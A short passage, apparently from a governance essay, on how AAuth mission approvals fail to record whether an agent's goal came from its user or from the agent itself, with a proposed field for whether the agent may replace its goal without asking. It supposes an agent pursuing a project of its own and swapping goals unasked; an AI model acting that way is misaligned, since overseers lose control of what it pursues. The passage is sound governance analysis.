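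An approved mission also doesn't show by itself who thought of the goal. In AAuth, the agent writes the proposal whether it is A, restating the subject its user gave it, or B, describing a project of its own. Singapore's framework for agents largely avoids this problem by defining agents as usually planning and acting "to achieve a user-defined goal" (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). That definition fits A well and B badly. A mission could cover both agents if it had one field for who first proposed the goal and another for whether the agent may replace the goal without asking.
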